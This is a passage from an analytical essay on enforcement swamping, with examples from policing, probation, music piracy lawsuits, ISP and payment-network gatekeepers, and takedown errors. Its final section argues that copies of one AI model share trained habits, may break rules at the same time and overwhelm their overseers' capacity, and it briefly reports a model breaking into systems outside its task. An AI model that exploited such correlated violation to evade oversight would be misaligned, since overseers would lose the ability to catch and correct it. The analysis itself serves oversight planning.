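2. Warn its members, in person if possible, about what will bring punishment.
3. Punish every violation in the group, and mostly leave everyone else alone.
4. Wait until violations in the group fall.
5. Keep enough capacity in reserve to punish members who still violate.
6. Use the rest of the capacity to add another group.

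In the earlier example of a town with varied gains, the authorities can punish 30 people a month and 66 are violating. If they choose a neighbourhood of 40 people, of whom 26 are violating, they can punish all 26. The next month, the only violators there are the ten residents who would violate even if punishment were certain. Punishing those ten leaves 20 punishments for a second neighbourhood of 20 people.

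| Month | Residents already under control | Of these, still violating | Residents added | Violators in the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 66 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 55 |
| 4 | 75 | 19 | 11 | 44 |
| 5 | 86 | 22 | 8 | 36 |
| 6 | 94 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 7 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Over the first six months, the authorities punish about as many people as they would have by choosing at random, but the town ends up with 25 violators instead of 66, without borrowing any staff. The drawback comes in the second month, when all 60 people outside the first neighbourhood violate because they have learnt that nobody is punishing them.

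Each step is also smaller than the one before, because holding the controlled neighbourhoods takes up more and more capacity. With a capacity of 20, the authorities could never control more than 80 residents, because a quarter of them would violate whatever the risk and use up all 20 punishments.

### Smaller groups and harsher penalties

In the town of 100 identical people where the authorities can punish only ten, if everyone breaks the rule, each person gains 10 and faces an expected penalty of 1.5. Doubling the penalty from 15 to 30 raises the expected penalty to 3, and so does confining enforcement to half the town. To deter anyone, the authorities must either raise the penalty above 100 or confine enforcement to a group of fewer than 15 people.

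Targeting a smaller group has two advantages over raising the penalty. Once the group complies, the authorities can move on to others, whereas if a harsher penalty is still too low to deter anyone, they keep punishing ten people every month. Harsher penalties can also reduce the capacity to punish. Hahn (2025) points out in *Swift and Certain Punishment* that a state can reuse its prison space less often when sentences are longer. A prison with 120 places can hold 120 people a year for 12 months each or 240 for six months each. If prison space is the limit, doubling the sentence halves the risk of punishment, so the expected penalty stays the same.

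Concentration helps less when the scarce step is detection. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Prieger, Kulick and Kleiman, 2016), a study funded by the tobacco company Altria, gives an example in which each shop can earn $300 a week from illicit cigarettes. Inspectors visit a tenth of the shops each week and fine violators $2,000. The expected fine is $200 a week, so every shop breaks the law. If the inspectors announce they will visit only shops with odd street numbers, those shops face an expected fine of $400 a week and comply.

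The inspectors can extend this to two-thirds of the shops but no further. They have to visit a shop to find out that it is complying, so compliance doesn't free any of their time. The town's authorities could keep expanding because they knew who was violating and spent no resources on residents who complied. Dynamic concentration therefore suits rules whose violations are easy to see but slow to prove or take many resources to punish.

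The authorities also have to decide whom to control first, and the worst offenders may not be the best choice. *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings* estimates that, under the US Clean Water Act, one more sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at infrequent violators as when they aim it at frequent ones. The main reason is that regulators seldom have to carry out a threat against infrequent violators.

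Lemos and Stein (2010) favour starting with the most serious violations. Violators will then scale back to avoid standing out, and the authorities can turn to the most serious of those that remain. This could work for a factory, which can discharge a little less waste each year. It is less useful where violators can only comply fully or not at all.

### Simulations of learning from experience

Kleiman and Kilmer tested the idea with computer simulations of people who don't know the enforcer's strategy. In the version that Prieger and colleagues describe, two people choose repeatedly whether to violate, and neither sees what happens to the other. Each starts with an estimate of the chance of punishment and revises it based on how often his own violations are punished.

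When the enforcer could punish one randomly chosen person per round, both people always ended up violating if they started out thinking punishment was unlikely enough, and always ended up complying if they started out thinking it was likely enough. Adding a second punishment per round, even temporarily, could move them from violation to lasting compliance. Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrating punishments could reduce the amount of punishment needed for this change, especially if the enforcer gave warnings first.

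The example of Al and Bob shows why. Each complies only if he thinks the risk of punishment is above two in three, and each starts out as if five of his last ten violations had led to punishment. If the enforcer punishes one of them at random each round, their estimates usually stay near one in two and both go on violating. By my arithmetic, there is about a one in nine chance that a run of punishments convinces one of them to stop, which exposes the other to certain punishment.

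If the enforcer punishes Al every round, six punishments raise Al's estimate of the chance of punishment above two in three, and he complies. Bob has meanwhile got away with six violations, so it takes 18 punishments to convince him. After 24 punishments in total, neither man violates. An enforcer who could punish both men at once would have needed only 12. Bob's six escapes led him to underestimate his risk of punishment, which a warning can prevent. If he knew that the enforcer was busy with Al and would come to him next, he would have less reason to treat those escapes as evidence about the future.

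### Why warnings help an overstretched regulator

Warnings can also save capacity after a violation. Norway's pollution authority usually sent a firm that broke its permit a warning letter and prosecuted only if the firm still didn't comply. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, argued that this practice helps the regulator keep control, even though it looks lax to give every firm a second chance.

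In one example, 1,000 firms must each spend $20,000 a year to comply. The regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions, and each dollar it spends on a case adds two dollars to the penalty. With ten violators, it can spend $10,000 on each case and impose a $20,000 penalty on each firm. With more than ten, the penalty per firm falls below the cost of complying, so every firm is better off violating the next year.

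Even firms that intend to comply sometimes fail, because an employee forgets a procedure or skips an inspection. If each firm has a 0.8% chance of such a mistake, about eight violate in a typical year. The chance that more than ten do is 18%, so the regulator will probably lose control within a few years. Recovering from universal violation would take a budget of more than $10 million, although just over $10,000 can sustain full compliance.

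If the regulator sends a warning letter first, it has to prosecute only the firms that make a second mistake after receiving one. The chance of two mistakes is 0.8% of 0.8%, or about one in 16,000, and the yearly chance of losing control falls to 1.7 × 10⁻²¹. Firms don't wait for the letter before complying, because those that comply late must also pay to prove that they have complied.

This result depends on the regulator detecting every violation. A firm that expects an inspection only one year in ten could ignore the rule until the letter came and save most of the cost. The tiny probability also depends on firms making mistakes independently. If 50 firms misread the same new rule, they would pass the tipping point together, though a letter explaining the rule would probably correct most of them.

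A warning given before any violation works differently, by changing what people expect. If the authorities warned everyone in the town with varied gains that violators would certainly be punished, the warning would come true as long as people believed it. But if more than about 34 people violated, everyone would see the threat fail. A warning to 30 people is safer, because the authorities can carry it out even if all 30 ignore it.

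### Focused deterrence in Boston and High Point

Police programmes called focused deterrence put much of this into practice. The best known is Boston's Operation Ceasefire. Researchers there found that about 1,300 gang members, less than 1% of the city's young people, were responsible for at least 60% of youth homicides. From 1996, officials told gang members face to face that if one of them killed someone, the whole gang would face every available penalty, including those for drug dealing and breaches of probation. They also offered help with jobs and schooling.

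Youth homicides fell by 63%. Hahn attributes the fall to punishment becoming more certain rather than harsher, but the two effects are hard to separate. One gang member whom officials had singled out received a federal sentence of nearly 20 years for possessing a single bullet. Youth homicide was also falling in other American cities. Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues (2005) compared Boston with other large cities and could not show that Boston's decline was unusual, partly because the yearly numbers were small.

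High Point, North Carolina, followed the procedure more closely. In 2004 the police chose one open-air drug market and gathered evidence against its dealers. They arrested the violent ones and invited the others to a meeting with relatives, neighbours and social workers. The police told these dealers that they already had a case against each of them and would pursue it if the dealer sold drugs again. After the first market closed, the police moved on to others in the city.

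The police had done much of the slow work of preparing cases before they made the threat, so they could threaten a whole market at once and carry out the threat quickly. Hahn reports that violent crime in the area fell by 57%. Later evaluations that used comparison neighbourhoods found a much smaller effect.

The systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, by Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan, combined 24 evaluations, 23 of them American. Nineteen reported at least one noteworthy reduction in crime. The average effect was about 0.38 standard deviations, which is usually considered moderate. Programmes aimed at gangs had the largest effects and those aimed at drug markets the smallest, partly because cities often struggled to carry out the drug market programmes as planned.

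None of the 24 evaluations was randomised, and those with stronger designs found smaller effects. Cities tend to start these programmes after an unusually violent period, when violence is likely to fall anyway. The true average effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.38, though luck alone is unlikely to explain the results in so many cities.

Later results are mixed. In Philadelphia, Caterina Roman and colleagues (2019) found fewer shootings in the areas where a programme operated, but no clear effect on the gangs it targeted. A randomised study in St Louis assigned people on probation and parole to a warning meeting, but many did not attend, which made the results hard to interpret. Baltimore began a programme in one police district in 2022 and later extended it to others. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that it reduced shootings and homicides in the first district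 by about a quarter. Violence was falling across the country by then, so the estimate depends on how well the comparison areas matched that district.

These programmes combine the threat of punishment with practical help and social pressure, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributes. A dealer who stops selling drugs after a meeting may fear prosecution, but he may also have taken a job or been persuaded by a relative. In Boston, clergy publicly rejected the excuses gang members gave for shooting people. The evaluations also focus on crime and seldom record how much police time it took to keep an area under control, so they provide little evidence that compliance freed police capacity for the next area.

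### Swift and certain sanctions

Programmes for people already under court supervision come closer to testing the threat by itself. In his 2009 book, Kleiman imagines a probation officer who can punish at most eight clients a week. Each client becomes more likely to violate after an unpunished violation and less likely after a punishment. Similarly, overworked officers in Honolulu let people fail drug tests many times without punishment, then asked a judge to send them to prison for years.

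In 2004 Judge Steven Alm began a programme called HOPE with 34 probationers. He warned them in court that every violation would lead to jail, usually for a few days. They phoned a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they had to take a drug test. Because few of them violated after the warning, the court could add more people, and the programme had about 1,500 participants by 2009.

Angela Hawken and Kleiman (2009) reported a randomised trial with 493 probationers. After a year the HOPE group had done much better than those on ordinary probation.

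| Outcome within a year | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests failed | 13% | 46% |
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Arrested for a new crime | 21% | 47% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |

The US Justice Department then funded a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with about 1,500 probationers. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) found no overall benefit. About 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the comparison group were arrested again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate trial of a similar programme in Delaware, with 400 probationers, also found no effect.

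Supporters and critics explain the failure differently. Critics such as the criminologist Francis Cullen concluded that threats of punishment do little to change people who need treatment for addiction or other problems. Before the results came out, Kleiman, Kilmer and Fisher had argued in *Response to Stephanie A. Duriez, Francis T. Cullen, and Sarah M. Manchak* that swift and certain sanctions improve on ordinary supervision and seem fairer to offenders because they are predictable. They also thought such sanctions could complement or replace the expensive formal process built around each offender's risks and needs.

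Alm thought the four sites had copied the sanctions without the rest of his approach, including the encouragement he and probation officers gave probationers. Lattimore and colleagues judged that the sites had mostly followed the model well. If both are right, the Hawaiian results depended on something the model left out, perhaps Alm himself, and other courts may not be able to reproduce it.

Another explanation is that Honolulu had more room for improvement. Its ordinary probationers were breaking the rules constantly with little response, as in a high-violation equilibrium. If officers at the four later sites were already responding to many violations, HOPE would have added less. The arrest figures give this some support, since 47% of the Honolulu comparison group were arrested in one year, compared with 44% of the later group over a longer period. But the two groups also differed in other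 ways, such as which drugs they used.

The HOPE trials test whether a small, nearly certain punishment deters people better than a severe but unlikely one. They don't test enforcement swamping directly, because the court promised each participant the same response however many others violated. The four-site result still weakens the case for dynamic concentration, which depends on certain punishment deterring the people who face it.

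South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme has a better record. Since 2005, courts there have required many people arrested for drink-driving to take a breath test twice a day. Anyone who fails goes to jail immediately, usually for a day or two. Beau Kilmer and colleagues (2013) compared counties before and after they introduced the programme and estimated that it reduced repeat drink-driving arrests by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. A later study of individuals found a larger reduction in rearrests and probation revocations among participants.

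These studies were not randomised, but counties adopted the programme at different times, which helps separate its effect from statewide trends. The programme also targets a single behaviour that a cheap test detects within hours. Participants usually pay for their own tests, so testing capacity grows with their number. Drug use and missed appointments are harder to monitor this closely, which may partly explain why HOPE was less reliable.

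Hahn also sees such programmes as a way to identify people whom threats don't deter. If someone keeps failing tests despite certain punishment, a court can send them to treatment. Identifying these people would also help an enforcer with limited capacity, who needs to know how much of that capacity they will use up.

### Displacement and decay

Braga, Weisburd and Turchan found no study in which concentrating enforcement caused significant displacement of crime to surrounding areas, and some in which crime fell nearby as well. After Boston revived Ceasefire in 2007, shootings by targeted gangs fell by about 31% relative to those by similar gangs. Shootings also fell by about 24% among untargeted gangs that were rivals or allies of the targeted ones. These gangs may have heard about the crackdown or had fewer attacks to avenge.

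Ordinary theft may move to a new place more easily than gang violence, because a thief can rob someone on the next street, while a gang member's enemies are particular people. In Bogotá, Christopher Blattman and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 2,000 high-crime streets and randomly chose some for extra patrols or for cleaning and better lighting. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, though violent crime may have fallen overall.

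Displacement also affects the procedure itself, because if ten dealers move from the first neighbourhood to the second, the police will need more capacity there than they expected. Moving through neighbouring areas in sequence may help, because officers holding the first area are close enough to respond in the next.

The effects can fade when a city stops maintaining the programme. Boston let Ceasefire lapse around 2000, and gang violence rose over the following years. In Oakland, California, a similar programme was associated with a fall of about 31% in gun homicides after 2012, but the city later neglected it, and homicides exceeded 100 a year from 2020 to 2023. They fell sharply after the city revived the programme in 2024. Homicides in other American cities rose and fell over much the same years, so Oakland's figures are only suggestive.

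In a low-violation equilibrium, a small reserve should be enough to keep violations down. Violence may have risen again in Boston and Oakland because the cities cut even that reserve, or because there was no second equilibrium and violence stayed low only while police kept up the full effort. Gangs also recruit teenagers who never attended the original meetings, so a city has to repeat its warnings even if everyone who heard them still believes them.

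### The case for random crackdowns

In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010), Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd proposed a different way to concentrate enforcement. The authorities choose a group arbitrarily, police it intensively for a short time and then choose again. They don't expect the first group to stay under control afterwards.

Inspectors can deter at most two-thirds of the cigarette shops in any week, and they gain nothing by targeting the same ones every week. If they drew a new two-thirds each week and announced the result, they would get the same compliance and treat every shop alike over the year.

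This advantage depends on the shops having similar gains. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between $0 and $600. If inspectors visit a tenth of all shops, the expected fine of $200 deters a third of them. If inspectors concentrate on half the shops, the expected fine of $400 deters two-thirds of that half, which is still a third of all shops, so the crackdown adds nothing. Concentration did work in the town with varied gains, which were also evenly spread, because each resident who complied freed a punishment for use elsewhere.

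Eeckhout and colleagues applied their theory to speeding in Belgium, where police announced some radar checks in advance. Fewer people sped during the announced checks. This is good evidence that drivers respond to visible increases in enforcement, but whether crackdowns work better than evenly spread checks also depends on how drivers behave the rest of the time.

Short crackdowns can reduce offending even after they end. Lawrence Sherman (1990) reviewed 18 police crackdowns and found that most reduced offending at first. The effect often wore off before a crackdown ended, but it sometimes outlasted a short one, presumably because offenders didn't know the police had left. Sherman suggested moving crackdowns from place to place to take advantage of this lingering effect.

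The better approach depends on what the authorities lack. Traffic police who are short of time to find speeding drivers gain little by staying on a road after drivers slow down. Police who know where the drug dealers are but are short of court dates have good reason to stay until dealing stops, because every dealer who quits is one fewer to prosecute.

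## Moving enforcement to gatekeepers

Dynamic concentration gives the authorities a smaller group to control at any one time. They can also enforce a rule against the few businesses that violators depend on. If a million people break a rule and the authorities can bring 100 cases a year, each violator has a one in 10,000 chance of punishment. But if all the violators rely on the same ten companies, 100 cases are more than enough to punish every company that serves them.

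The penalty still has to exceed what a company gains by serving violators. If a company earns $50 a year from each of 100,000 violators, turning them away costs it $5 million a year, so a $1 million fine won't stop it from serving them.

Someone still has to find the violators among the company's customers. Employers who report wages to the tax office can do this with little extra work because they already keep the records. A company that has to investigate customers one by one may run out of staff, just as the authorities did.

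The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who did not commit an offence but could have prevented it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He argued that this makes sense under four conditions:

1. Penalties against the violators themselves fail to deter them.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop the violation.
3. The gatekeeper can detect and prevent violations at a reasonable cost.
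4. Violators can't easily go elsewhere.

Enforcement swamping is one reason direct penalties fail. The American record industry spent more than twenty years looking for a gatekeeper that met the other conditions.

### Suing people who shared music

In the early 2000s, tens of millions of Americans used peer-to-peer networks to copy music from one another's computers without paying. The record companies first sued the businesses that ran the networks. They won most of these cases, according to EFF (2008), a digital rights group that opposed the industry's lawsuits, but users kept moving to new networks. After Napster closed, users went to Aimster and AudioGalaxy, then to Kazaa and LimeWire, and later to BitTorrent, which has no central company to shut down.

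In September 2003 the industry's trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), announced lawsuits against 261 users. *Lesson Spurned*, a study of how downloaders reacted, describes the main goal as deterring the mass of users rather than stopping the people sued.

Over the next five years the industry sued, threatened or settled with at least 30,000 people, or about 6,000 a year. If 20 million people were sharing music, each had about a one in 3,300 chance of being targeted in a given year. Most of those sued settled for between $3,000 and $11,000. At $4,000 a settlement, the expected cost of sharing music was about $1.20 a year, slightly more than the price of one song from Apple's online store.

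The need to identify users limited how many people the industry could sue. Its investigators could see a user's IP address, but only the internet provider knew the customer's name. At first the RIAA demanded names without filing a lawsuit, and it issued more than 3,000 such demands before an appeals court ruled against the practice in December 2003. After that, the RIAA had to file a suit before it could ask for a name. It also sometimes got the wrong person. It accused one grandmother of using a program that did not run on her Macintosh, and sued a woman who had died months earlier.

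The lawsuits had some effect at first. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, then rose to 18% in early 2004. Some people may have just stopped admitting to it, but researchers who tracked over 2,000 file-sharers also found that sharing fell, though plenty of music remained available. An expected cost of $1.20 should have deterred almost nobody, so the publicity probably led people to overestimate the risk.

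In December 2008 the RIAA said it would stop suing individual file sharers, except for particularly serious offenders. By then it had sued more than 35,000 people, according to a newspaper report cited in Geist's *RIAA Abandoning P2P Lawsuits* (2008). JURIST's *RIAA abandons lawsuits for filesharing* (2008) describes preliminary agreements under which internet providers would warn customers the RIAA suspected of file sharing and eventually cut off those who continued.

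### Internet providers and Cox v. Sony

The resulting warning scheme, which five large providers joined, did not start until 2013. It didn't require providers to disconnect anyone, and it ended in 2017. A 2009 French law also relied on repeated warnings, but it covered only peer-to-peer networks, so people could avoid it by switching to streaming.

American providers also had a legal reason to act. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protected them from copyright damages if they met certain conditions, including closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Websites that stored users' files also had to remove material promptly when a copyright owner sent a valid notice.

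Cox Communications, a provider with millions of subscribers, did not join the warning scheme. A monitoring firm working for the record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices in roughly two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). That is about 220 a day. Cox warned and suspended some customers, but it limited how many notices it accepted from the industry each day. Over this period, it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills.

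The record companies argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers to preserve its revenue, as Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts. The bill-paying figures partly support this argument because they show that Cox could disconnect people when it had a reason to, but they don't show that it could have identified infringers as reliably as it identified unpaid bills.

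A jury found against Cox in 2019 and awarded $1 billion for about 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling on liability.

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought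 the Court should have kept other grounds for liability, according to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers.

The decision removed most of the threat that the industry's strategy depended on. Previously, a provider that ignored notices risked enormous damages. Now it risks very little, while disconnecting a customer still means losing a subscription. The protection in the 1998 law also matters less to a provider that wouldn't be liable anyway. Record companies can still sue individual users, but as in 2003, there would be far too many infringers to sue them all. Otherwise they need providers to cooperate voluntarily, or Congress to give providers new duties, such as blocking pirate sites.

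The threat had serious drawbacks, though. A notice is an accusation that no court has checked. Disconnecting an account also punishes everyone who shares it, such as a family or all the guests in a hotel. A provider facing a $1 billion verdict has good reason to disconnect people before checking the accusations against them.

### Mistaken and excessive takedowns

Websites that store users' files face a similar choice with each notice they receive. Under American law, a website that wrongly keeps a video online could owe up to $150,000, while removing a lawful video may lose it only a few cents of advertising revenue. Even a 1% chance of paying $150,000 costs $1,500 on average, so a cautious website will remove videos that are probably legal.

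In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom tested how carefully internet providers check complaints. It posted an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten providers. It then complained about the text in the name of an invented society, using a free email address. Seven of the ten removed it.

Few complaints today get even that much human attention, because there are so many. By late 2025, copyright owners had asked Google to remove about 15 billion web addresses from its search results. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) analysed a sample representing 108 million earlier requests, most of them to Google, and found that 4.2% targeted material that plainly didn't match the work allegedly infringed. Over a quarter raised other doubts. At the same 4.2% rate, 15 billion requests would include 630 million such errors, though the software that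 finds infringement has changed since the study.

YouTube reported about 2.2 billion copyright claims in 2024 through its automatic matching system. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won most of those disputes. These figures don't establish how many of the claims were wrong, because some uploaders don't know they can object or are afraid to, and those who do object are most likely to dispute the claims they expect to win.

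Notices can therefore swamp a gatekeeper much as violations swamp the police. Software can send a million notices with little more effort than one, while the number of people available to check them stays roughly fixed. If the gatekeeper limits how many notices it accepts, as Cox did, mistaken notices crowd out valid ones. If it acts on every notice without checking, anyone can use a false one to silence a critic or a competitor.

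Deadlines add to the pressure. Since May 2026, American platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Fast removal matters a great deal to victims, but the deadline leaves little time to check requests, and the law does not require platforms to let the person who posted the image appeal.

Blocking can also affect people who aren't accused of anything. In 2025 Spanish internet providers, acting under a court order won by the football league LaLiga, blocked internet addresses that carried pirate broadcasts of matches. Some of these belonged to Cloudflare, a company that serves many websites from the same address, so unrelated sites became unreachable too.

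### The banks behind spam

Payment companies have been more effective gatekeepers than internet providers, at least for a while. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) examined nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam emails over three months in 2010. They traced shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software to 45 sales programmes, then tried to place 120 orders to see which banks received the money. The 76 orders that got far enough to identify a bank led to only 13 banks, three of which handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

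| What a seller needed | Supply | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | About 900 registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month, even for a host that resists complaints |
| An account for card payments | Few banks willing to take the risk | Setup fees and a delay of days or weeks |

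The banks were good gatekeepers because they were hard to replace as well as concentrated. A single Russian registrar, NauNet, supplied almost 40% of the spam-advertised domain names, but a seller who lost a name there could buy another elsewhere within minutes. Changing banks was much harder. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank had not appeared before.

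McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied brand owners' complaints to Visa and MasterCard about suspicious shops. A brand owner would buy something from a shop, find out which account received the money and report it to the card network, which could fine the seller's bank. The account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The researchers completed 429 orders with 40 programmes over about two years. They compared accounts that had received complaints with accounts that fell out of use without a complaint.

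| Next result after an account fell out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints evidently drove sellers to other banks, but these figures don't show that they drove many out of business. Software sellers were hit harder, with no further order succeeding after 6 of the 16 accounts that received complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. Those numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. Savage (2013) dates Microsoft's first complaints to November 2011. That month, one programme told the spammers who advertised for it that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another.

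McCoy and colleagues thought the software campaign worked because it covered every programme and pursued each new account, so no bank had much to gain from accepting these sellers as customers. Complaints about medicines were less comprehensive, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable.

A test purchase cost at most a few tens of dollars, while a seller could lose more than $1 million when an account closed. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller accused of a crime could lose all the money held back.

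Sellers also pay gatekeepers to tolerate them. A company that processes payments for risky businesses might charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. Some web hosts charge extra to ignore complaints. These deals are more tempting when many sellers depend on a few gatekeepers. If 1,000 sellers would each pay $10,000 a year to stay in business, a single bank could earn $10 million by serving them all. Visa and MasterCard can counter this by threatening to expel the bank, which would then lose its honest customers too.

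Many sellers responded by making their accounts harder to trace. They telephoned new customers, demanded identity documents or rejected cards from banks that investigators used. These checks also put off real customers, and one advertiser for a drug programme complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other sellers disguised what they were selling. The share of medicine orders carrying a false category code rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012. Two software programmes kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

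By 2016, specialist firms were helping sellers of counterfeit goods to keep accepting card payments despite complaints, according to a talk summary from USENIX (2016). The 2011 success against software sellers is therefore good evidence that gatekeepers can stop a trade quickly, but not that the trade will stay stopped without further effort.

### Private punishment without a trial

Payment companies can ruin a lawful business as easily as an unlawful one. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and MasterCard to stop serving Backpage, a classifieds website that carried sex ads. Both did so within days. A federal appeals court later ordered the sheriff to stop the pressure, ruling that he had used threats to suppress speech. But Backpage had already lost most of its card payments without anyone having to prove a case against it.

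Companies can also act without any official involvement. In July 2025, after payment companies raised concerns, the online game shop itch.io removed all its adult games from search results while it reviewed them. Developers of legal games lost sales too. They could complain to the shop, but they had no hearing before the payment companies.

In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) examines large firms that regulators expect to inspect other businesses and punish them through contracts. He considers this a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that poor design would create "unaccountable authority". A right to appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that danger. But appeals take time to decide, so offering them reduces the system's enforcement capacity.

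### When violators can route around a gatekeeper

A seller who loses an account will replace it if the new one is likely to last long enough to pay for itself. If a replacement costs $50,000 and the seller earns $2,000 a day, the account has to last 25 days. A $1 domain name that earns the seller $50 a day pays for itself in less than half an hour, and no complaints process could remove it nearly that fast. Closing accounts can therefore end a trade that removing domain names would only hinder.

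Gatekeepers reduce the number of cases the authorities need to bring, but a trade with enough sellers can still swamp the authorities. If 40 sellers have one account each and the authorities can close 60 accounts a month, an account lasts about 20 days on average, which is too short to make replacing it worthwhile. If they can close only 40 a month, an account lasts 30 days and all 40 sellers stay in business. At that capacity, accounts close too soon to pay for themselves only if there are fewer than about 33 sellers.

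Violators may also manage without the gatekeeper. In 2012, software sellers who had lost their card accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin without much success, because customers preferred to pay by card. That preference could disappear as customers get used to other ways of paying.

Internet providers are hard to replace, since many American households have access to only one or two fast services. But a file-sharer can avoid being reported to his provider without leaving it. For a few dollars a month, a virtual private network will route his traffic through another company's computers. Investigators then see that company's address instead of his and send their notices there. The company may be in another country and may keep no record of who was using the address.

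## Why many copies of one AI model can violate at once

In the earlier example of the town with varied gains, some residents would violate at any risk and others almost never would, so they did not all break the rule together. When a company runs thousands of copies of one AI model, the copies vary much less. If one copy breaks a rule in a certain situation, many others in the same situation may break it too, at about the same time.

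### Instances and shared weights

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. The developer loads the same weights onto many computers to do many jobs at once. Each running copy is called an instance and has its own task and record of the work so far. Developers usually call an instance an agent if it can use tools, such as a web browser, and work through a task over many steps.

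Training gives a model habits as well as skills. For example, a model might learn to look for a shortcut when it can't solve a problem, and every instance then starts with that habit. The instances therefore have correlated dispositions, meaning they tend to respond alike to the same situation. They get their habits from the same training, unlike drivers who park illegally, who may each have picked up the habit separately.

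Copies of one model still don't behave identically. A model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability and usually picking one at random according to those probabilities, so two copies with the same task can diverge within a sentence. Over thousands of steps, a small early difference may lead one copy to solve the task and the other to get stuck.

In preliminary experiments in 2026, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products rather than in a bare test set-up.

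### How correlation changes the numbers

Suppose 1,000 instances each have a 1% chance of breaking a rule, and their overseers can deal with 50 violations. On average, ten instances will break the rule. Whether a capacity of 50 is enough depends on how far the actual number can rise above ten.

If the instances behave independently, the number of violations has a standard deviation of about 3. More than 50 violations would be over 12 standard deviations above the average. In practice that never happens, so the overseers can deal with every violation.

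If the instances are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that none of them violate and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten violations, but when all 1,000 instances violate at once, the overseers can deal with only one in 20.

Real instances fall somewhere between these extremes. Write *N* for the number of instances, *q* for the chance that each violates, and *r* for the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number of violations, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

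*Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part before the square brackets is the variance if the instances acted independently, and the part inside adjusts it for each instance's tendency to act like the other *N* − 1.

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of the number of violations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.003 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 32 |
| 1 | 99 |

A correlation of only 0.003 doubles the standard deviation, because 1,000 instances form almost half a million pairs.

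A correlation of 0.1 could arise if something about the tasks gave every instance an 11% chance of violating on about 9% of occasions, and none violated on the rest. Each instance's overall chance would still be 1%, but on a bad occasion about 109 would violate, more than twice what the overseers can handle.

To estimate how correlated violations are across instances, a developer has to run many instances in each situation. If the violation rate is 1%, running a single instance in each of 10,000 unrelated situations should produce about 100 violations whether the correlation is 0 or 1, so this test will not reveal the danger of many instances violating at once.

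The danger doesn't shrink as an organisation grows. With 100,000 independent instances, there would be about 1,000 violations, with a standard deviation of 31, so overseers who could handle 1,200 would be safe. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 3,150, so violations could far exceed that capacity. An insurer has the same problem if all the houses it covers stand on one flood plain, because selling more policies there doesn't spread the risk.

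Many instances of one model can break a rule at once without the feedback behind enforcement swamping, in which violations lower the risk of punishment and so lead to more violations. The instances don't violate because the risk has fallen, and they need not know that other instances exist. They dilute the risk only after they have broken the rule, as householders do when they all water their lawns on the first hot Saturday of a hose ban.

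### The attack on Hugging Face

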